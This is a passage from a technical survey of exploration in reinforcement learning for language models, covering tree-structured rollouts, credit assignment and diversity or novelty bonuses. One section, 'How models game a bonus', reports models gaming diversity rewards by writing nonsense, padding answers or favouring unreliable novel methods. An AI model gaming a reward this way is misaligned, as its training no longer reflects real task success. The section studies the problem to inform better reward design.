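independent rollouts, where m is the number of leaves in a tree and the sum runs over the trees. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, take this formula from the theory of cluster sampling. For two trees of 4 leaves with ρ = 0.5, it gives 8 / (1 + 0.5 × 3) = 3.2. The same tokens would buy 5 independent rollouts, so the trees are a poor purchase if the aim is to estimate the average. A tree of m leaves breaks even at ρ = 1/(m + 1), which is 0.33 for two leaves and 0.2 for four.

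Fu and colleagues measured the correlation in 512 trees from a search agent, a model that answers questions by alternating between reasoning and calling a search tool. The correlation was 0.39 among leaves that shared the first turn and 0.59 among leaves that shared the first four. Both values are above the break-even point, even for a tree of two leaves. However, the formula simplifies real trees, where some pairs of leaves share much more text than others.

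Exploration depends less on the average than on the chance of finding a correct answer, and there the result depends on where the difficulty lies. Take a prompt with a success rate of 0.02 and two trees of 4 leaves that branch at the midpoint, at a total cost of 5 rollouts:

| Chance of a good first half | Chance of a good second half | Correct answer among 5 separate rollouts | Correct answer in the two trees |
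|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 9.6% | 14.5% |

Trees help when the model usually starts well and fails later. If it rarely starts well, most branches grow from a prefix that can't succeed. In Zhou and Li's Countdown experiments, trained models had stopped choosing certain first operations, so adding branches after the first operations they still chose would not have recovered the lost solutions.

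### How a tree gives credit to steps

The trainer can give each step in a tree its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives one advantage to a whole rollout. It first computes each node's value, which is the average reward of the leaves below it. It then compares each step with its siblings, the alternatives that follow the same text.

Suppose an agent writes two first turns, A and B, and continues each of them twice. Only the continuation A1 ends in a correct answer:

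| Step | Value | Value minus parent's value | GRPO advantages, summed | Tree-GRPO advantages, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn A | 0.5 | +0.25 | +1.15 | +1.15 |
| Turn B | 0 | −0.25 | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| A1 (correct) | 1 | +0.50 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
| A2 (wrong) | 0 | −0.50 | −0.58 | −1.58 |
| B1 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| B2 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Ordinary GRPO already favours turn A here, because A appears in one successful rollout and one failed one, and their advantages add up to +1.15. For the later steps, GRPO penalises A2, B1 and B2 equally, but sibling comparison penalises only A2. This is because A2 failed after a good start, while B1 and B2 did equally badly after a poor one.

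TreeRL (Hou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and TreePO (2025) both credit intermediate steps based on the outcomes of the leaves below them, according to *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026). TreeRL samples each new continuation from the current policy and computes credit relative to the group. TreePO also aims to make generation more efficient. Tree methods like these often use tokens or sentences as nodes, so the boundaries between steps are somewhat arbitrary.

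#### Tree-GRPO

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use complete agent turns as nodes. Each node contains a thought, an action such as a search query, and the result that the tool returned. Their method, Tree-GRPO, works like this:

1. The model writes M independent trajectories in parallel, and each one starts a tree.
2. The sampler picks N random turns in each tree, leaving out the final answers.
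3. The model continues from each chosen turn to a new final answer.
4. The trainer normalises each leaf's reward twice, once within its own tree and once across all the trees, and adds the two results.

The sampler can repeat the second and third steps, but one round was enough in the main experiments. Because the sampler picks the turns at random, the inference engine can generate all the branches of a round in parallel, which classical tree search doesn't allow.

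In the last column of the table, A and B are the opening turns of two trees. Within tree A, the correct leaf gets +1 and the wrong one gets −1. These cancel on the shared turn (exactly, if both rollouts have the same length), so the within-tree part affects only the turns where the rollouts differ. Turn A's credit comes from the comparison across trees.

Ji and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Qwen2.5-3B. The budget is measured in complete trajectories per prompt, and accuracy is the average percentage on four sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining several pieces of evidence:

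| Advantage | Budget 4 (2 trees, 2 branches each) | Budget 8 (2 trees, 6 branches each) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rollouts | 31.8 | 31.4 |
| Across trees only | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Within trees only | Collapsed | 34.6 |
| Both | 36.8 | 36.4 |

At both budgets, having more leaves accounted for 2 points of the gain and the within-tree comparison for the other 3. Within-tree credit alone is unreliable because an average over three leaves is very noisy. Adding the two advantages makes the total larger relative to the KL penalty, so part of the gain may come from a relatively weaker penalty.

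Most steps in a real tree have no sibling to compare with. In the 22-leaf trees that Fu and colleagues examined, 81.8% of internal nodes had only one child. Sibling comparison therefore gives more precise credit at a few turns, while the steps in each long stretch between them still share one value.

#### More trees or more branches

For a fixed budget, the sampler can start many trees with few branches or a few trees with many. Ji and colleagues varied this on the same 3B model. The costs below use M + n/2, with n counting the branches of all the trees:

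| Sampling | Cost | Leaves | Single-hop accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rollouts | 2 | 2 | 46.5 | 14.9 |
| 1 tree, 2 branches | 2 | 3 | 49.7 | 31.6 |
| Separate rollouts | 4 | 4 | 48.1 | 31.8 |
| 2 trees, 2 branches each | 4 | 6 | 50.0 | 36.8 |
| Separate rollouts | 8 | 8 | 50.0 | 31.4 |
| 4 trees, 2 branches each | 8 | 12 | 50.8 | 35.1 |
| 2 trees, 6 branches each | 8 | 14 | 50.4 | 36.4 |
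| Separate rollouts | 16 | 16 | 51.2 | 33.9 |
| 8 trees, 2 branches each | 16 | 24 | 51.7 | 36.1 |
| 6 trees, 3 branches each | 15 | 24 | 51.7 | 36.5 |
| 4 trees, 5 branches each | 14 | 24 | 51.2 | 37.3 |

On multi-hop questions, the number of trees seems to matter little in the range tested. Fewer trees with more branches scored higher, but the evidence that they are better is thin. At a budget of 8, the two large trees' whole lead over the four smaller ones comes from Bamboogle, a benchmark of only 125 questions, where they solved eight more. The four smaller trees were slightly ahead on the other three benchmarks combined. At the largest budget, four more Bamboogle questions account for two thirds of the difference.

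The effect is clearest at the smallest budget. With two separate rollouts per prompt, the model hardly learned to answer questions that need several searches, while a single tree more than doubled its accuracy. A group of two rollouts has a non-zero advantage only if exactly one succeeds, so even one more leaf helps.

Tree-GRPO has not always done well in other researchers' comparisons. Fu and colleagues report that, with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 39.8% on multi-hop questions and 52.0% on single-hop ones, below plain GRPO's 44.5% and 55.2%. Ji and colleagues themselves reported a gain of only 1.4 points on multi-hop questions with that model.

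### Directing growth with Monte Carlo tree search

Random growth uses as much compute on unpromising prefixes as on promising ones. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to play Go, favors nodes that have led to good results or that it has rarely visited. DeepSeek tried it while developing R1 and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek found it hard to train a model that could judge partial solutions reliably.

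Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, avoid a learned judge by using only the verifier's marks on finished answers. The nodes are reasoning steps, and the search on a problem goes through this cycle:

1. **Expansion:** The model writes several candidates for the next step and continues until it reaches final answers or the depth limit. To choose among siblings, the search uses the standard score Q + λ√(ln N(parent)/N), where Q is the average value per visit and N counts visits.
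2. **Choosing a path:** If an answer is correct, the search uses its path for the next stage. If all the new answers are wrong, it takes the wrong path with the lowest average token entropy.
3. **Backup:** The search passes the result, +1 or −1, back to the steps on that path.
4. **Selection:** The search compares all unexpanded nodes in the tree and picks the one with the highest priority.

The low-entropy rule picks the wrong path the model generated most confidently, where a correction should be most useful. Wu and colleagues found that this worked better on every benchmark than picking a random wrong path or the least confident one.

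In the backup, step i of a path with l steps receives a share max(i/l, 0.1) of the result. A correct path of four steps therefore adds 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 to the totals of its steps. Failures subtract in the same proportions, except that a failure can't lower the total of a step that already has a positive value. A success replaces a negative total instead of being added to it. A step with one success and nine failures can therefore keep the total from its success, and only the division by visits lowers its average. These values help to rank nodes, but they aren't estimates of success rates.

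The priority of an unexpanded node s at depth d is

F(s) = λ₁ tanh(Q(parent)) + λ₂ H(s) + λ₃ √(d / d_max)

where H is the policy's entropy there. The first term favours nodes below a successful parent, and the last favours deep ones. Depending on the sign of λ₂, the search prefers uncertain or confident nodes. Comparing all the nodes at once saves the usual walk down from the root and lets the search leave a subtree that only looked good locally.

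Searching every prompt would take too much compute, so DeepSearch first samples four ordinary answers per problem and searches only the problems with a success rate below 25%, which with four samples means no correct answers. If the search solves a problem but the model's success rate on it is still below 25% after training, DeepSearch stores the solution. When the problem comes up again, DeepSearch skips the search and combines the stored solution with fresh ordinary rollouts. This guarantees a correct answer in the group, but it adds to the off-policy mismatch because the stored solution was generated with older weights.

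A 1.5B model trained this way averaged 62.95% on mathematics benchmarks, with 5.7 times fewer GPU hours than extended ordinary training. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the search from those of the filter and the stored solutions. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the search more directly in *Maximizing Rollout Informativeness under a Fixed Budget*, giving every method 16 leaves per prompt. In their setting, DeepSearch's more elaborate search had no advantage over choosing branch points at random. DeepSearch reached 28.6% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 29.1% for Tree-GRPO, which branches at random, and 27.7% for GRPO.

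### Adaptive trees for agents

#### Expanding where the answer becomes more likely

A search agent's partial progress is easier to measure than a mathematician's, because a useful document makes the right answer more predictable. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, use this to decide where a tree should grow. Their method, IGRPO, inserts the reference answer after each partial history h and computes the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's tokens. This is the score s(h). The information gain IG(h) is the increase in the score from the parent node to h, and the node's value is

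val(h) = (s(h) + IG(h)) / 2

At every stage, IGRPO draws a fixed number of nodes to expand, with probabilities proportional to exp(γ val(h)), where val(h) is the value of node h. Suppose the parent's score is 0.3, one search raises it to 0.6 and another lowers it to 0.2. The two resulting nodes have values of 0.45 and 0.05. With γ = 1, the better node gets 60% of the expansions on average, and with γ = 5 it gets 88%. With γ = 0, all nodes are equally likely to be expanded.

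This tilts the sampling toward trajectories with high cumulative value. With a very large budget, a trajectory o would appear with probability proportional to π(o) exp(γV(o)), where π(o) is its probability under the policy and V(o) is the sum of its nodes' values. Zhang and colleagues treat this distribution as a teacher and don't correct the update for the tilt, so the model trains partly on histories it would reach less often by itself.

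With five expansions per stage, IGRPO averaged 39.9% over seven question-answering benchmarks on a 3B model and 44.6% on a 7B model. GiGPO, the best method with separate rollouts, scored 37.0% and 42.8%, and Tree-GRPO scored 35.9% and 40.8%. On the 3B model, growing the tree at random (γ = 0) lowered IGRPO's average to 35.5%, below GiGPO, so IGRPO's lead comes from where it grows the tree rather than from using a tree at all. The 4.4-point gain is surprisingly large for a preference as mild as γ = 1, and the experiment would be worth repeating with several seeds.

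Giving IGPO one more rollout per prompt closes most of its gap with IGRPO. IGPO, which uses information gain as a reward for separate rollouts, averaged 28.1% on the four multi-hop benchmarks with five rollouts per prompt and 30.4% with six. IGRPO reached 31.3%, but each of its training steps took about a fifth longer than IGPO's with five rollouts, which is roughly the time a sixth rollout would add.

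IGRPO also needs a short reference answer whose probability it can compute, so it suits factual questions but not programming tasks graded only by tests. In mathematics, a half-finished derivation may leave the final number as hard to predict as before.

#### The submodular view

Hu and colleagues aim to get as much learning signal as possible from a fixed number of leaves. They propose an objective for the whole tree that combines coverage of high-value states, novelty of the visited states, and contrast, which is the number of nodes whose children have different outcomes. They argue that this objective is submodular, meaning that each expansion adds less the more the tree already contains. For a submodular objective that never decreases as nodes are added, picking the best next node each time achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

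Their selection score, which they derive from this objective, is

Q(v) + c√(ln N(parent) / (N(v) + 1)) + λ_H H(v) − λ_C C(v) − λ_D d(v)

where Q is the average result below node v, N counts visits, H is the entropy of the tokens that choose an action, C is the cost in tool calls, and d is the depth.

The 63% guarantee doesn't follow from the paper's definitions, because one part of the objective, coverage, can decrease as leaves are added. Coverage is the average value of the leaves minus half their variance. If a tree has one correct leaf, worth +1, and gains a wrong one, worth −1, its coverage falls from 1 to −0.5. The paper's own formula also contradicts its claim that independent sampling leaves hard prompts without a signal regardless of the budget. At a success rate of 0.01, the chance of a zero-advantage group falls from 85% with 16 rollouts to 8% with 256. The score is best treated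 as a reasonable heuristic and judged by its results.

With 16 leaves per prompt, their method, InfoTree, raised a 7B model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 27.7% with GRPO to 30.2%. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that use tools, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 56.0%. Of the 16 leaves, 12 were ordinary rollouts and only 4 were branches. On the AIME, how credit was assigned mattered more than which branches were chosen, since the same trees with plain GRPO advantages reached 28.5%. InfoTree also used more compute than GRPO for the same number of leaves, with 56 forward passes and 51 tool calls per step, compared with 32 of each for GRPO.

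An optional component predicts whether one more rollout at T = 1.2 would produce a different outcome in a tree whose leaves all have the same one. Hu and colleagues report that it raised the share of trees with mixed outcomes from 58.1% to 76.3% with less than 5% more leaves, and that the extra rollout succeeds 78% of the time when every leaf has failed. The 78% figure is hard to believe. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, a prompt with 16 failures in a row would have a 6% chance of success on the next attempt, and a slightly higher temperature seldom changes that chance much.

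### The bias from choosing branches

A tree of rollouts can give a biased estimate even when every branch comes from the current policy, because the sampler decides where to branch. In the simplest case, three continuations share a prefix and the trainer counts each piece of text once, so the continuations together get three times the prefix's weight in the update. Lu and colleagues correct this by dividing the weight equally among the children at each branch point.

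They tested the correction on a frozen 1.7B model, comparing the gradient from trees with one from many separate rollouts. As they added branches, up to 15, the relative bias of the uncorrected gradient rose from 0.13 to 0.49. With the weights, the bias stayed between 0.12 and 0.13.

The weights remove the bias only if the sampler chooses branch points before observing what follows them. Suppose half of all continuations from some step succeed. A sampler tries one continuation, stops if it succeeds, and tries a second if it fails. Half the time, the observed average is 1. The other half, it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5, for a mean of 0.25. Retrying failures therefore raises the expected estimate to 0.625, although the true success rate is 0.5.

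Lu and colleagues accept some of this bias in exchange for finding more correct answers. Their search, OPTS, branches where a rollout did worse than a learned value model had expected. In mathematics, it also credits the steps before a branch point with the best continuation instead of the average, which raises the estimate in the example to 0.75. They intend this to reinforce the steps that lead to a rare solution before the model can reproduce it reliably. They also prove an upper bound on the bias that shrinks as the share of prompts with branches falls, so branching on fewer prompts is one way to control it.

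With 4,096 rollouts per update, OPTS-TTPO achieved higher average accuracy than PPO on 902 mathematics problems for all four Qwen3 models tested, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. Coverage, measured by pass@32, also rose slightly for all four, by 0.4 to 2.3 points.

#### SIPO

Choosing where to branch can distort a tree even if the choice doesn't depend on outcomes. Fu and colleagues studied AT²PO, a method for search agents that picks existing turns with high surprisal, meaning the model gave their text a low probability. The sampler then returns to the start of such a turn and generates an alternative. Unlikely turns tend to lead to worse outcomes than typical ones, so the original turn is at a disadvantage to its new sibling.

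In early training, chosen turns had advantages 0.076 lower on average than fresh turns from the same parent, while the advantages of two fresh turns differed by only 0.001. The parent's value includes the chosen turn, so it is too low, and the error carries over to earlier steps.

Their remedy, Selective-Inference Policy Optimization (SIPO), makes three changes without adding leaves:

- It standardises the surprisal scores before subtracting a penalty for turns that already have siblings, so that the penalty keeps the same relative strength as the policy changes.
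- It writes two fresh turns at each of three places, where AT²PO writes one at each of six.
- It corrects the value of the chosen turn by subtracting a × h(r, n).

Here a is the slope of the relation between score and outcome, which SIPO estimates from all candidates in the previous batch. The function h(r, n) is the expected value of the r-th largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. With 20 candidates, h is 1.87 for the top one and 0.59 for the sixth. If the slope is −0.09, the correction adds 0.17 to the top candidate's value and 0.05 to the sixth's.

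Fu and colleagues checked the correction on 1,536 pairs of chosen and fresh turns. The predicted difference was −0.105 and the observed difference was −0.078, so the formula gets the direction right but overcorrects by about a third. Raising the chosen turn's value makes sense when estimating its parent's value, which should reflect typical continuations. But SIPO also uses the raised value to reward the turn itself, and if unlikely turns really do end worse, their low value is correct and raising it rewards them too much.

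SIPO's average accuracy was 0.75 to 1.45 points higher than AT²PO's on multi-hop questions and 0.51 to 1.18 points higher on single-hop ones, depending on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, SIPO scored 46.6% and AT²PO 45.8% in the main comparison, while the local version with all three changes switched off scored 43.0%. SIPO's gain is therefore 0.8 or 3.6 points, depending on the baseline. When the changes were tested separately, standardising the scores helped most (1.5 points), and the value correction added 0.4. SIPO's trees also produced 20% more training tokens than the version without the changes, despite having the same number of leaves.

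Surprisal poorly predicted where branching is useful. Its correlation with whether sibling rollouts ended differently was between −0.05 and 0.11. Choosing better branch points might improve these trees more than a better correction for the current ones.

### Tool use and single-turn mathematics

Trees have practical advantages when an agent uses tools. Each turn ends with a complete action and a result, which makes it a natural node. All branches can reuse earlier tool results, as in ARPO. Different queries return different documents, so sibling branches are likely to stay distinct. In contrast, two continuations of a derivation often converge again, as the pruning experiments with LATR showed.

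The best evidence within one study comes from Ji and colleagues, who trained five models on both kinds of question. Most single-hop questions take one search and one answer, so their trees have a depth of about 2 and leave little room for step-level credit. Tree-GRPO's gains over GRPO, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +4.1 | +7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.9 | +5.0 |
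| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.3 | +10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.6 | +3.5 |

Four of the five models gained more on multi-hop questions. Part of the difference may come from learning to keep searching, because the tree-trained agent made 3.0 tool calls per multi-hop question and the GRPO-trained one made 2.4. The gains do not keep growing with the length of the task. On BrowseComp, where answers can take dozens of web interactions, the 14B model's score rose only from 2.4% to 2.6%, which Ji and colleagues attribute to a lack of suitable training data.

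The results of Hu and colleagues can't confirm the contrast between tool use and single-turn reasoning, because their model could also call a Python interpreter while solving mathematics problems. The gains on GAIA (11.2 points) and the AIME (2.5) fit the contrast, but those on the other four tool benchmarks were between 5.4 and 6.7 points, about the same as on MATH500 (6.7) and OlympiadBench (6.5). For mathematics without tools, the accuracy gains of about 1 to 2 points from OPTS-TTPO are a better guide, although it differs from the agent methods in its algorithm, its models and the way it chooses branches.

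## Rewarding diversity and novelty

A diversity bonus makes unusual rollouts more rewarding and leaves the sampler alone, so sampling stays on-policy. The reward becomes

r′ = r + wb

where r is the verifier's reward, b is the bonus and w is its weight. The hard part is defining b, because a program can check whether an answer is right but not whether an idea is new. Researchers have used rare final answers, unusual internal representations and differences in the text as stand-ins for new ideas.

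### Rare final answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, count final answers rather than reasoning texts, which vary endlessly. Counting answers is practical because their untrained models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many samples.

They first compared all the rollouts of a GRPO run with the same number of samples from the untrained model. The run solved questions faster early on, but by the end it had solved fewer than the untrained model. It also produced fewer distinct answers on questions it never solved, although those questions give no reward signal. The loss of diversity apparently spread from the solved questions to the unsolved ones, which fits Zhou's account of how a model stops finding rare solutions.

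Their bonus is

b = min(1, √(1/N))

where N is how often the model has already given that answer to that question. The trainer adds b to the advantage, with a weight of 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.2 for Qwen2.5-7B. This plain version helped the model solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test scores. It still pays for a wrong answer that the verifier has rejected many times, and Song and colleagues suspect that these pointless repeats hurt generalisation.

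They therefore tried subtracting a baseline, either the average bonus of the other rollouts in the group or a constant. Another variant ignores history and penalises a rollout by the share of the group that gives the same answer. Suppose four rollouts are all wrong, and the constant is 0.5:

| Final answer | Times seen before | Plain bonus | Minus the others' average | Minus 0.5 | Batch penalty |
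|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 16 | 0.25 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 12 | 16 | 0.25 | −0.33 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.67 | +0.50 | 0 |

GRPO would learn nothing from this group. With the constant baseline and a weight of 0.2, the rollout that ended in 40 gets an advantage of +0.10 and the two that ended in 12 get −0.05. On their easier training set, Song and colleagues set the constant to 1, so the bonus can only penalise repetition. Both baseline variants drop the bonus when every rollout is correct, because it would push the model away from the right answer.

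The table below gives results after 700 updates, in percent, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and three seeds:

| Method | Llama pass@1 | Llama pass@32 | Qwen pass@1 | Qwen pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.5 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
| Plain bonus | 23.3 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| Constant baseline | 22.8 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| Batch penalty | 23.8 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

Llama was trained on the easier set and Qwen on problems from DAPO's set. Much of Llama's gain in pass@32 comes from avoiding a late decline. At their best checkpoints, GRPO and the batch penalty scored essentially the same, at 46.5% and 46.7%.

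The batch penalty increased variety mostly among wrong rollouts. In the Qwen runs, it raised their entropy from 0.096 to 0.153, but raised the entropy of correct rollouts only from 0.080 to 0.086. Variety among wrong answers can still help on an unsolved question, because each new wrong answer rules out one possibility. On 996 questions that Llama had failed in all 512 attempts, both the constant baseline and the batch penalty solved more than GRPO did. However, training on those questions alone did not improve test scores with any of the methods.

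Counting answers can't reward a different line of reasoning that reaches the same answer. It also works only for tasks with few possible answers, which rules out proofs and most programming.

### Unusual internal representations

#### RepExp

RepExp, which Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, compares the activations inside the model. For each rollout, it averages the last layer's hidden states over all tokens, projects the result onto a few random dimensions (32 in most runs) and subtracts the group's mean. The resulting vector h earns the elliptical bonus

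b = hᵀ S⁻¹ h, with S = λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ

where the sum runs over the rollouts in the group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps S invertible. The bonus lies between 0 and 1, and it is large when h points in a direction that few other rollouts share.

In one dimension, if three similar rollouts have h = 1, a fourth has h = −3 and λ is 1, then S = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 13. Each similar rollout gets 1/13, or about 0.08, and the unusual one gets 9/13, or about 0.69.

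RepExp's weight is only 0.01, so these bonuses add 0.0008 and 0.0069 to the reward. If one of the three similar rollouts is the only correct one, the unusual rollout's advantage barely changes, from −0.58 to −0.57. If all four are correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the small differences between bonuses, as in Guided-RLVR. The unusual rollout then gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, almost regardless of the weight. With standard GRPO advantages, RepExp therefore acts mainly on problems that the model already solves every time, where it favours unusual correct solutions.

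In groups where every answer is wrong, the same scaling would reward unusual failures at full strength. Tuyls and colleagues found that the bonus hurt performance in these groups, so they switched it off for them.

Each method trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with groups of 8 and three seeds. GRPO raised pass@k at small k but fell below the untrained model at large k. RepExp matched or beat the untrained model at large k, with small losses at small k. On the 2024 AIME, its pass@80 matched GRPO's pass@256, although the same 30 problems were also used to choose the checkpoint. Each step took 1.37 times as long as with GRPO because the base model had to process every rollout again. Taking the hidden states from the current policy would avoid this extra pass.

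The trained model's responses were also less probable under the untrained model than GRPO's were, which Tuyls and colleagues take as a sign of new behaviour. But they measured the probability of correct and incorrect responses together, so the low probabilities don't show that the new behaviour solves problems.

How well the bonus works depends on the quality of the representations. In a test without training, RepExp selected a few varied responses from a large pool to send to the verifier. With strong models such as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, finding a correct answer took far fewer checks than with random selection. With weak models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, RepExp's selection was no better than random or was worse.

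#### Random network distillation

RepExp compares a rollout only with its own group, whereas random network distillation, an older method from classical reinforcement learning, compares it with everything the run has produced so far. Two small networks receive the same features of a rollout. The target has fixed random weights, and the predictor learns to reproduce the target's output. The predictor becomes accurate on kinds of text it has often been trained on, so a large error indicates that a rollout is unlike earlier ones.

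Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, use hidden states from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. The bonus is the average over these layers of

‖f\*(h) − f(h)‖ / √d

where f\* is the target, f is the predictor and d = 512 is the size of their output. They give correct rollouts a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, pay the bonus only to correct rollouts, and use a weight of 0.5. Take a group with these prediction errors:

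| Rollout | Prediction error | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| Correct, familiar | 0.1 | 1.05 |
| Correct, unfamiliar | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Wrong, very unfamiliar | 0.9 | −1 |

Because the features leave out the prompt, a technique that the model often uses on other problems counts as familiar even on a problem where nobody has tried it.

### Differences among whole rollouts

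DIVER, the method of Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, compares the text itself. Its textual diversity uses BLEU, a standard score for the overlap of word sequences between two texts:

TD(i) = average of 1 − BLEU(i, j) over the other rollouts j

Its equational diversity is the share of formulas in a rollout that appear in no other rollout of the group:

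ED(i) = (formulas found only in i) / (all formulas in i)

Suppose three rollouts are correct. Two contain the same four formulas, and the third has four formulas, three of them unique. Their equational diversity is 0, 0 and 0.75. A wrong fourth rollout whose formulas are all unique would score 1, but DIVER gives the bonus only to correct rollouts. It also caps the bonus and lowers its weight during training.

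With 8 rollouts per prompt on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO with a raised clipping bound averaged 40.7% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy rose to 42.3% with textual diversity and 43.0% with equational diversity. On three benchmarks outside the training domain, it rose from 55.2% to 58.4% with textual diversity and 56.5% with equational diversity. Measuring diversity over only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens worked less well than measuring it over the whole response.

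Hu, Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that their bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, based on a classical result about rewards that equal the change in some quantity from one state to the next. Such rewards cancel over an episode only if the quantity ends at a fixed value, and here it ends at the diversity of the finished rollout. A large enough bonus paid to every rollout could therefore give a diverse wrong answer more reward than a correct one. The theorem doesn't prevent this, but restricting the bonus to correct rollouts does.

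### How models game a bonus

The easiest way for a model to get a diversity bonus is to write nonsense. When every rollout in a group is wrong, only the bonus distinguishes them, so if all rollouts can get it, the strangest one receives the highest advantage. Punjwani and Goldblum found that giving the bonus to all rollouts made training unstable, because the model could raise its reward with "novel garbage". Tuyls and colleagues saw a related problem with responses sampled at T = 1.5, the only pool where selecting by novelty did not help, probably because incoherent text looks unusual in representation space.

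In DIVER's ablation, Hu, Zhang and colleagues gave the diversity bonus either to all rollouts or only to wrong ones. In both cases, responses grew extremely long during training and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor.

With outcome-based exploration, another way for a model to exploit the bonus is to attach an unusual number to its usual reasoning. Song and colleagues therefore exclude the final answer's tokens from the update, so the model can earn the bonus only through the reasoning that leads to the answer.

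Giving the diversity reward only to correct rollouts removes the incentive to write pure nonsense, but the reward can still be exploited. Adding four irrelevant formulas to a correct rollout that contains four common ones can raise its equational diversity from 0 to 0.5, and rewording a solution raises its textual diversity.

The model can also give up reliability for novelty. With rewards of 1 and 0, a familiar method that always works earns 1.00 on average. An unusual method that works 80% of the time and earns a bonus of 0.3 when correct averages 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, so training favours the less reliable method. For example, Punjwani and Goldblum's Qwen3-1.7B, trained with a weight of 2, gave an average of 23.6 different final answers per problem on the 2024 AIME, compared with 8.5 after plain DAPO. Each problem has one correct answer, so almost all of these different answers were wrong.

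### What correct-only bonuses give up

A bonus given only to correct rollouts has no effect when no rollout is correct, since every advantage in the group is still zero. With GRPO's usual normalisation, it also has no effect when exactly one rollout is correct. In a group of 8, a single correct rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 1 or 1.5, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the reward.

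A diversity bonus given only to correct rollouts can change the update only when a group has at least two of them. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.02, a group of 8 has no correct rollout 85% of the time and exactly one 14% of the time, so the bonus matters in only about 1% of groups. At a success rate of 0.5, it can matter in 96% of them. The bonus can preserve variety on prompts the model already solves, but it can help with unsolved prompts only if that variety carries over to them.

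Long tasks make this limitation worse. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) analyses a task that requires H correct actions in a row, each with probability ε, so the success rate is ε^H. With ε = 0.5 and H = 10, a fixed policy needs about 128 groups of 8 attempts on average before one contains a success, and a bonus given only to correct attempts has no effect until then.

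### Conflicting evidence on novelty bonuses

RepExp's results suggest that a novelty bonus can go straight into the reward of the model in training. Punjwani and Goldblum report that doing this with random network distillation lowered accuracy:

| | RepExp | Random network distillation in DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, Ministral-3-3B |
| Weight of the bonus | 0.01 | 0.5 |
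| Recipients | All rollouts, unless all are wrong | Correct rollouts only |
| Baseline at large k | GRPO, below the untrained model | DAPO, above the untrained model |
| Reported effect on coverage | Preserved or raised up to k = 256 | Pass@64 lower by 0.2 to 0.9 points |

Both findings could be true. RepExp repaired a loss of coverage that GRPO had caused, while DAPO had caused no such loss at k = 64, so the bonus had less to repair. The bonuses also differ in kind and strength. Punjwani and Goldblum tried an elliptical bonus only in the separate explorer described below.

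They also report that the model trained with the bonus fell modestly below its starting point on benchmarks of general knowledge, logic and instruction following. They attribute the drops to the verifier, which checks only mathematics, so training doesn't detect when the search for novelty damages other abilities. DIVER, by contrast, was more accurate than GRPO outside mathematics.

The accuracy figures for DAPO with the bonus have a serious problem. For all three models and all seven values of k, the score is three quarters of the way from the untrained model's score to DAPO's, to within 0.01 points. For Qwen3-4B, pass@1 is 61.06 untrained, 62.20 for DAPO with the bonus and 62.58 for DAPO. Separate training runs would not produce this pattern 21 times, so the figures can't count as measurements without an explanation. The paper also plots a decline over several bonus weights and three seeds,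 but the case that a correct-only bonus harms accuracy is weaker than its table suggests.

### A separate explorer

Punjwani and Goldblum's remedy, Exploration-Distillation, lets one model search and another learn from what it finds. One round goes like this:

1. An explorer starts from the current model and trains with DAPO plus the novelty bonus.
2. A filter keeps the explorer's solutions that are correct, finish within the token limit and contain no repetition loops.
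3. From these, it keeps the shortest solution to each problem, up to 500 in total.
4. A student, which also starts from the current model, trains on the kept solutions by ordinary supervised fine-tuning.
5. The student continues with DAPO and no bonus.

The student never receives a reward for novelty, so the explorer can become unreliable without damaging the final model. Several explorers can run in parallel and pool their solutions, and the student can serve as the starting point for another round. Over four rounds, the weight of the novelty bonus falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

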